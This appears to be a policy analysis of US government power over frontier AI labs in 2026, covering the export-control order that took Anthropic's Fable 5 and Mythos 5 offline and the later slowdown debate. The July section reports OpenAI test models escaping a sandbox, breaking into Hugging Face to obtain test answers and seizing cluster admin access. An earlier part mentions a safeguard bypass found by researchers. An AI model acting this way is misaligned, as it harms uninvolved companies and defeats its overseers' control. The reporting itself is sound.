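*Youngstown* does not protect a lab from losing government business. Anthropic invoked it against Trump's order to the agencies, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim, although Anthropic won on other grounds. *Youngstown* also took 55 days from seizure to final ruling. The steel companies got their mills back intact, but a government that held an AI lab for 55 days could copy its models, and returning the lab would not undo the copying.

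Congress could nationalize a lab by statute. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the owner of the country's fissionable material and of most facilities for producing it. Judges would probably accept that Congress has similar power over AI, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading lab. The government could buy the chips and the models, but it could not force the researchers to stay.

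### The case for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for government control in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI, probably in partnership with the labs, much as it works with defense contractors. He thought that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that a technology that could decide wars should be under a chain of command with constitutional checks, not under a company's chief executive. He also argued that a secure national lead would leave time to make the technology safe, whereas companies racing each other would have none.

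In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. It proposed giving the labs funding and contracts, not seizing them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, goes further. In the better of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American projects and move most of their computing power to the leader. This ending was not meant as a recommendation, but it shows why someone worried about safety might want fewer labs.

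In 2026, Hegseth based his argument on democracy. He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people should decide the armed forces' future, "not unelected tech executives." Many people who dislike how he treated Anthropic could accept that principle, because if a company did build the most powerful weapon in the world, it would be strange to leave the company in charge of it.

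### The case against

A president who wants to break the law normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, would be especially useful for that purpose. Aschenbrenner's constitutional checks would have to work inside a secret project that judges, legislators and reporters would know very little about.

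State control could also slow research. Many of the labs' best researchers are foreign nationals, who would struggle to get security clearances. Secrecy would make it harder for researchers to check each other's work. This might please people who want AI to develop more slowly, but it would slow safety research too.

A national project meant to beat China might provoke it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would not wait while the United States built a decisive weapon, and might sabotage the project. Aschenbrenner would reply that Chinese spies already threaten private labs, and that a government can guard a site better than a start-up can.

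The dispute with Anthropic also raises the concern that officials could use national security as a pretext for seizing a lab. If the government had the power to seize labs, it would be available to the same officials who made contradictory threats against the company.

State ownership would make a halt legally simple, since the president could stop his own project without going to court. He would also be held responsible for more of the damage, because the project's failure would be his. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

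## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Trump administration stopped Anthropic's best models without seizing the company. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Three weeks before the letter, President Trump had refused to sign a much milder, voluntary measure, saying it might get in the way of the American lead over China.

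### The order Trump postponed

In April Anthropic had given a few companies an earlier Mythos model to help them repair their software. The model could find unknown security flaws and combine them into working attacks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that such attacks might harm the financial system. Officials drafted an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

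Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of AI executives. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything to get in the way of that lead." A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation," so the China argument may have been only part of the reason.

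Developers were free to ignore the postponed order, so it could not have halted anything. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned on May 26 that abandoning the order would not keep the government out of AI. They argued that without an agreed process, the White House would improvise under pressure when the next AI cyber threat came, and would probably overreach.

On June 2 Trump signed a revised version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Like the May draft, the order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But a standard clause near the end preserves agencies'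 existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### June 9 to 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners, and sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that block many cybersecurity requests. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the June 9 release several times and heard no objection.

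Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, to get the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale.

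Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

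Accounts of June 12 differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one official's remark to Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them." An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Both versions could be partly true if the early calls were vague.

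Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave the models to any foreign national without a license, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline. The letter did not require a worldwide shutdown, but officials had demanded one that afternoon, so the result almost certainly did not surprise them.

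### A letter instead of a rule

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, can send one privately to a single company without publishing a proposed rule, collecting comments or holding a hearing. It also does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not required it.

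Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

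Many outside lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

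The government's best reply may be that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from that version.

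Both provisions raise further problems. The military-intelligence rule covers only particular countries, but the letter also barred Canadians and Britons. On June 18, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

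Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein thought it plausibly had the authority, because the export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, which might include a model's answers about cyberattacks. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* called the government's case persuasive, reasoning that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

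No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No ruling therefore prevents another official from sending a similar letter to stop a model. Kessler seemed to welcome this. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 order.

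The letter required a license to share the models with foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could still have used them and trained new ones. Even on the strongest reading, export law would be an awkward way for an official to stop a training run.

### How strong was the evidence of danger?

Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as the reason but contained no technical evidence. Sacks claimed that the bypass gave people a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had put sales ahead of safety. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already obtained Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

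Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, arguing that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

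Anthropic's later tests support much of this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Two independent security experts, Katie Moussouris and Alex Stamos, examined the Amazon research or an analysis of it and found nothing that justified the order. If they are right, removing Fable because of this bypass prevented almost no harm.

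Kessler, citing CAISI, insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call." CAISI would have had only about a day to study Amazon's finding, although the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, their judgment is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

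The worry about Mythos was more substantial. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so a copy in the wrong hands could do serious damage, and Anthropic's expanding list of partners gave officials some reason to doubt its judgment. But that danger was a reason to check the list, and Anthropic had already shown that it would remove a partner on request. The danger did not obviously justify withdrawing Fable from the public.

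### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. By June 16 the talks had stalled, reportedly because officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Ten days later Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and agencies, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained offline, although it had more safeguards. An official who feared foreign spies might still sensibly prefer a powerful model limited to known users to a safer one that anybody could use.

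Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and public access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the order still inconveniences customers slightly.

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then published its own commitments. It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards, quickly report significant bypasses, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a shared industry standard. Anthropic was already doing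 some of this, but it had just refused a government request and was now promising much of what the June 2 order had described as voluntary.

### What the order cost

Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, such as Opus 4.8, but this was not always simple. Businesses had to trace every internal tool that might call Fable indirectly and check whether foreign employees could access it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Legion claimed that each day without the model disrupted its product. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so most customers had not had time to build much on it, and the same order six months later would have done far more damage.

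The bigger commercial worry was future revenue. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, and that valuation depended on selling its best models abroad. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that if the restriction lasted, it was "not great news for U.S. tech firms," according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). After access returned, Bove noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that investors would still have to consider the risk of another shutdown.

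Allied governments lost access to a tool for defending their own networks. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call." Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the cutoff proved that the United States had a real kill switch and was willing to use it.

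The American government evidently took such remarks seriously. On July 16 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable telling them to counter talk of a "kill switch" in American technology. It called the idea exaggerated and denied that the government had any "magic button," according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The cable argued that pausing narrow uses of a technology was different from a kill switch. This was hard to argue to Europeans who had just seen two models go offline overnight, and Kessler was boasting about his bureau's tools that same week.

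It is too early to measure how much business American labs will lose. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to build AI independent of foreign suppliers, but most presumably began before June. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance, and he recalls that foreign distrust of US technology companies outlasted the reforms that followed. The comparison may be too gloomy, since the leaks revealed years of secret activity and the June order lasted less than three weeks. But in both cases, foreign customers learned that US security agencies could override their American suppliers.

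### GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relented over Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Only about 20 customers could use Sol, the strongest model, and the administration had approved each of them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI did not name the customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier.

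OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking computers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for serious risk. OpenAI objected to this kind of vetting as a long-term arrangement but went along with it for the short time it lasted.

Each company had to keep its best model from the general public for a few weeks at most. But OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so it avoided the disruption and the headlines. The government also didn't have to defend a legal theory in OpenAI's case. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest models, with no law or oversight. That criticism fits OpenAI's case even better than Anthropic's, because the letter in Anthropic's case was a decision that someone could challenge in court.

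### Why the usual costs did not deter the order

The halt happened partly because officials had a legal power ready to use. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. In May, the White House had invited executives to a public signing, which gave opponents of that order a date and a text to campaign against. In June, the industry had almost no time to organize before the models went offline. But the legal power explains the speed of the halt better than the decision to order it, because Commerce could have sent the same letter in May, and its lawyers had to stretch the rules to send it at all.

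Security concerns also changed the role of China in the argument. In May, competition with China was a reason not to burden American labs, but in June officials feared that China would use an American model. In terms of the official's rule, some of the China problem had moved from C, the cost of a halt, to H, the harm that a halt would avert. The letter's stated reason, the NSA's lobbying and the suspicions about the Korean company all support this explanation. So does Kerry's experience in 2013, when he had to push the White House to consider commercial damage in a discussion that was entirely about national security.

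But officials had known about the dangers of Mythos since April, and that had not been enough to get a voluntary order signed in May. The warnings from Amazon and the other companies were new. If a serious attack had followed, Bessent and Lutnick would have had to explain why they had ignored the warnings, so a, their share of the harm, had risen. No official has admitted to thinking this way, but it would help explain why they acted so quickly on a report that experts found unimpressive.

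Anthropic was also out of favor with the administration. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, and Sacks had accused it of scaring people to win regulation that suited it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and one told Axios that none of them passed the bar set by Mythos. Hurting Anthropic may therefore have done the administration little political harm, or even pleased some of its supporters.

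A White House official denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The treatment of OpenAI gives this some support, since OpenAI was on much better terms with Trump and still had to hold back its model. Bad relations probably explain why the administration gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and threatened it with prosecution, but talked with OpenAI. Anthropic had also refused to withdraw Fable when asked, whereas OpenAI agreed to a limited release, so favoritism doesn't entirely explain the difference.

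Finally, officials may have expected to reverse the order soon. Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved." Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) reported that on the following Monday a senior official expected a resolution to take longer than a few days, which still suggests weeks rather than months. But the letter applied "until further notice," and all these remarks came after the order, when officials had an obvious reason to calm investors.

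This is the least certain of the four explanations for the decision, but it may matter most for a longer halt. An official can stop a three-day-old model for 18 days while customers use the previous version and investors wait for news. An official who planned to keep it off the market for a year would have to expect customers to leave, the lab to sue and a judge to decide whether using a chatbot is an export.

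## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the refusal to slow development

On July 11, 2026, ten days after Anthropic restored public access to Fable, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. The Trump administration let OpenAI handle the break-in, although it had earlier stopped Anthropic's models over harm they might cause. In September the heads of several leading labs called for a joint slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea.

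### The break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several of its models could attack software, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions it sells, in a closed environment that it thought was cut off from the internet. The models found a way out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable research prototype, which did most of the damage and which the company never meant to release.

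Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials but had not tampered with public models. The company did not yet know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alarms went off only on July 19, by which time the models had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the models to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced the connection on July 21.

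On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed some of the behavior in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI monitored much of its training for misbehavior but not these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have caught the models more than a day before they breached Hugging Face.

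The known damage from the incident was modest, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot," and Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own.

### What officials did

OpenAI briefed the administration before disclosing the incident publicly, according to an unnamed source cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that a White House official said on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, knew about the disclosure and was monitoring the situation. No federal agency is known to have restricted the models or published findings about what went wrong.

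Other officials were more active. Lawmakers and state attorneys general asked OpenAI to explain itself, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Modern Action's *OpenAI pauses parts of training after AI-agent breach* (2026), a summary of press reports. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees and argued that the incident showed why government agencies should test models. House members introduced bills, including one that would let officials shut down a model.

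Officials had been writing the White House's testing framework since Trump ordered it in June, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. The August 4 briefing on the framework was therefore not a response to the incident.

Officials may have responded quietly partly because they had little power to demand information. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires a lab to report an internal model or an accident involving one. They think the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws such as California's SB 53, so the public and the government learned only what the two companies chose to tell them. Both companies disclosed a good deal, but a less forthcoming lab could have kept quiet, at least until its victim traced the attack.

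### Whose decision was the pause?

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company moved staff to security and safety work, and says the changes delayed its research at significant cost.

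The evidence suggests that this was OpenAI's own decision. On August 7 the company announced that it was slowing work on Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Astra played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI's safety policy required better safeguards before development continued. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials could have pressed the company in private, as they had over GPT-5.6 in June, but no evidence of that has emerged.

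OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run remained on hold until August 28, two days after it published its report on the incident. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had investigated the models' behavior, but OpenAI did not need permission from them or anyone else to resume.

The pause shows that a leading lab can stop a large training run for a few weeks and survive. It is weaker evidence about a long halt or one the company opposes.

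### Why the response was milder than in June

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported danger | A way around Fable's safeguards, and fear that China would get Mythos | An actual break-in at another company |
| Models | Both released | One released, one internal |
| Company's first response | Refused to withdraw Fable | Stopped the tests and shut down the internal model |
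| Federal response | Binding order that took both models offline | Briefings and monitoring |

Favoritism is an obvious possible explanation, since Anthropic had fought with the Pentagon and OpenAI's president had donated to Trump's super PAC. But OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6 in June despite its ties to Trump.

A better test came in October, when a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. This gave the administration another reason to punish a company it disliked, and this time the model had done something wrong. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration instead told all AI companies to report and fix such behavior. Anthropic's relations with the White House may have improved by then, and filing visa forms is less alarming than breaking into a company. Still, the case suggests the administration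 is lenient when models misbehave in testing, whoever made them.

Export law also suited OpenAI's case poorly. The prototype had no customers, and export rules could not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from testing it. This explanation is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because foreigners could use that model and Commerce could have restricted it on the theory it had used against Fable.

However, restricting Sol might have achieved little. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI was testing its own product, and officials did not have this result in July. But they knew the attack had happened during a test with reduced safeguards, so it was reasonable to treat the public version as a different risk.

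OpenAI's own steps probably mattered most. By the time officials heard about the break-in, Hugging Face had removed the intruders, and OpenAI was already stopping the tests and securing the prototype. A halt would therefore have averted little harm from that model, which made H small in the official's rule. Anthropic gave officials no such excuse to leave it alone in June, because it refused to take Fable down.

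That reasoning applies to the model that had just escaped but not to the next one. A regulator could have required OpenAI to prove that its test environment was secure before resuming, as the FAA did with the 787's batteries. OpenAI had good reasons to be careful without an order, but it had also missed the warning signs in May. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the same prototype had escaped from closed environments during other tests.

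Two other differences may have mattered. In June, officials feared that a Chinese group would use an American model, a kind of threat that security agencies know well. The July incident involved software doing what nobody wanted, with no foreign enemy behind it. Rubio had also told diplomats, only days before OpenAI's disclosure, to play down talk of an American "kill switch," so it would have been embarrassing to use one on the country's best-known AI company.

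The incident also supplied an argument against restricting models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. If American models are harder for defenders to use, C should include that disadvantage as well as lost sales.

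### The labs ask to slow down

In August the leading labs still disagreed about pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that while OpenAI held back training, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

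In an essay on September 12, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted the labs to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and jointly slow down to work on safety. He thought this would require safety standards coordinated by democratic governments, and negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he argued that one company acting voluntarily would not be enough.

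OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Anthropic researchers had also issued safety warnings, which prompted some lawmakers to ask for new rules. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes the lab leaders' statements as "new commitments," but a promise to slow down jointly requires little of any lab until one of them has to slow down first.

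The best argument in the labs' defense is that each may be unable to slow down first. As an invented example, suppose a joint slowdown would cost a lab $10 billion in delayed sales but spare it $30 billion in expected losses from a disaster, so the lab should want it. If the lab slows alone, it loses $40 billion as customers leave, and it avoids only $5 billion in expected losses because its rivals could still cause the disaster. It should therefore keep going unless the others slow too, and the same is true of every lab with the same numbers. Each lab can sincerely want a rule that makes them all slow down, even though it would not slow down alone. A government can impose such a rule, while competitors who agreed among themselves to delay their products might face antitrust suits.

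### Trump's refusal

Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. He called the fears a hoax. During a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he told a conference audience in Los Angeles that robots were not going to take over the world. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy."

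David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that a lab should slow down if it thought its unreleased models were frightening. He said he would support that decision, but told labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He suspected them of seeking regulatory capture through rules that would hold back newer rivals. He added that they already had a selfish reason to be careful, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits.

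Sacks had some good evidence. OpenAI had just paused training without asking anyone, and on September 28 it halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns, so labs can evidently exercise some caution on their own. Congress had also passed no law saying what a coordinated slowdown would require, how long it would last or who could end it. A president who agreed to one might have to invent the rules himself, as Lutnick had done in June. But a lab gives up much less in a two-week pause than it would in the slowdown Amodei had in mind, and the threat of lawsuits is a poor deterrent when a disaster would be so large that the company could never pay for the damage.

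Whether the refusal counts as deterrence depends on what Trump believes. If he thinks the danger is close to zero, he would refuse even if a slowdown had no downside for him. His remarks about hoaxes and robots support that reading, but his remarks about China and growth suggest that he would refuse even if he were more worried. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he said on September 29 that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology bigger than the industrial revolution. AI investment was lifting economic growth and the stock market, and the midterm elections were weeks away.

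### Why lobbying is not enough to explain it

Stigler's theory can explain why large companies asked for regulation, but it explains less well why the administration refused. If the leading labs had captured the administration, it would have given them what they asked for.

A different part of the industry may have won instead. Huang, who dismissed the risks as overblown, sells more chips when the labs build faster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, which wants light rules, so even OpenAI's leaders did not all agree. There is also some reason to doubt the labs' sincerity, because they could look responsible by calling for a slowdown that they expected Trump to reject, without having to slow down themselves. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

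But Trump did not need persuading, since he had given much the same reason in May for refusing to sign a voluntary testing order. A slowdown is politically risky for a president even when the companies agree to it. An official who ordered a willing company to halt would avoid a lawsuit and perhaps hostile advertising, but would still be blamed for a weaker economy or a Chinese breakthrough.

The scale of the request also mattered. Amodei was asking the administration to slow every leading lab at once, with no obvious end date, whereas the June order had affected one company for 18 days.

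### Xi's visit to Washington

Amodei's plan depended on talks with China, and Trump had an opportunity for them when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but no agreement to slow development has emerged from the visit. Trump explained a few days later, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading."

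His point about bargaining was reasonable, because a country that is ahead gives up more by stopping than one that is behind, and a promise not to train a model is hard to check. But the leading country also has the most to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint, and it may lose that advantage if it waits until China catches up.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might think US intelligence was responsible. After July, that scenario is no longer far-fetched, and a quick phone call could prevent a dangerous mistake. The channel would not stop either country from building such a model.

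### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised robust internal controls on their models, an independent auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The controls were to include protections against models getting into systems unexpectedly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The July incident was roughly this kind of failure.

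Trump called the accord "morally binding." In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Amodei signed it but told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before.

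The accord's defenders can fairly say that it took days to arrange, while a statute might take years, and that it covers models inside the labs, which export controls barely affect. It also left open the possibility of making the steps law later. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of such hacking incidents were likely to grow. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center instead wanted legal liability and regulation, and wanted to change the race because it pushes the labs into unsafe decisions.

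Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one vice chair is Emil Michael, who had handled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It warned the labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

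The original accord had no deadlines, but on December 3 the task force and the six companies set some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that this "adds heft to the agreement." By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

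Dates make it easier to see who has broken a promise, and an auditor might notice a problem like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the accord has no clear consequences for companies that don't comply. If an auditor did find a dangerous model, the company would decide whether to stop it, unless an official was willing to interpret another law broadly enough to intervene.

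## Would halting one US lab shift the balance with China?

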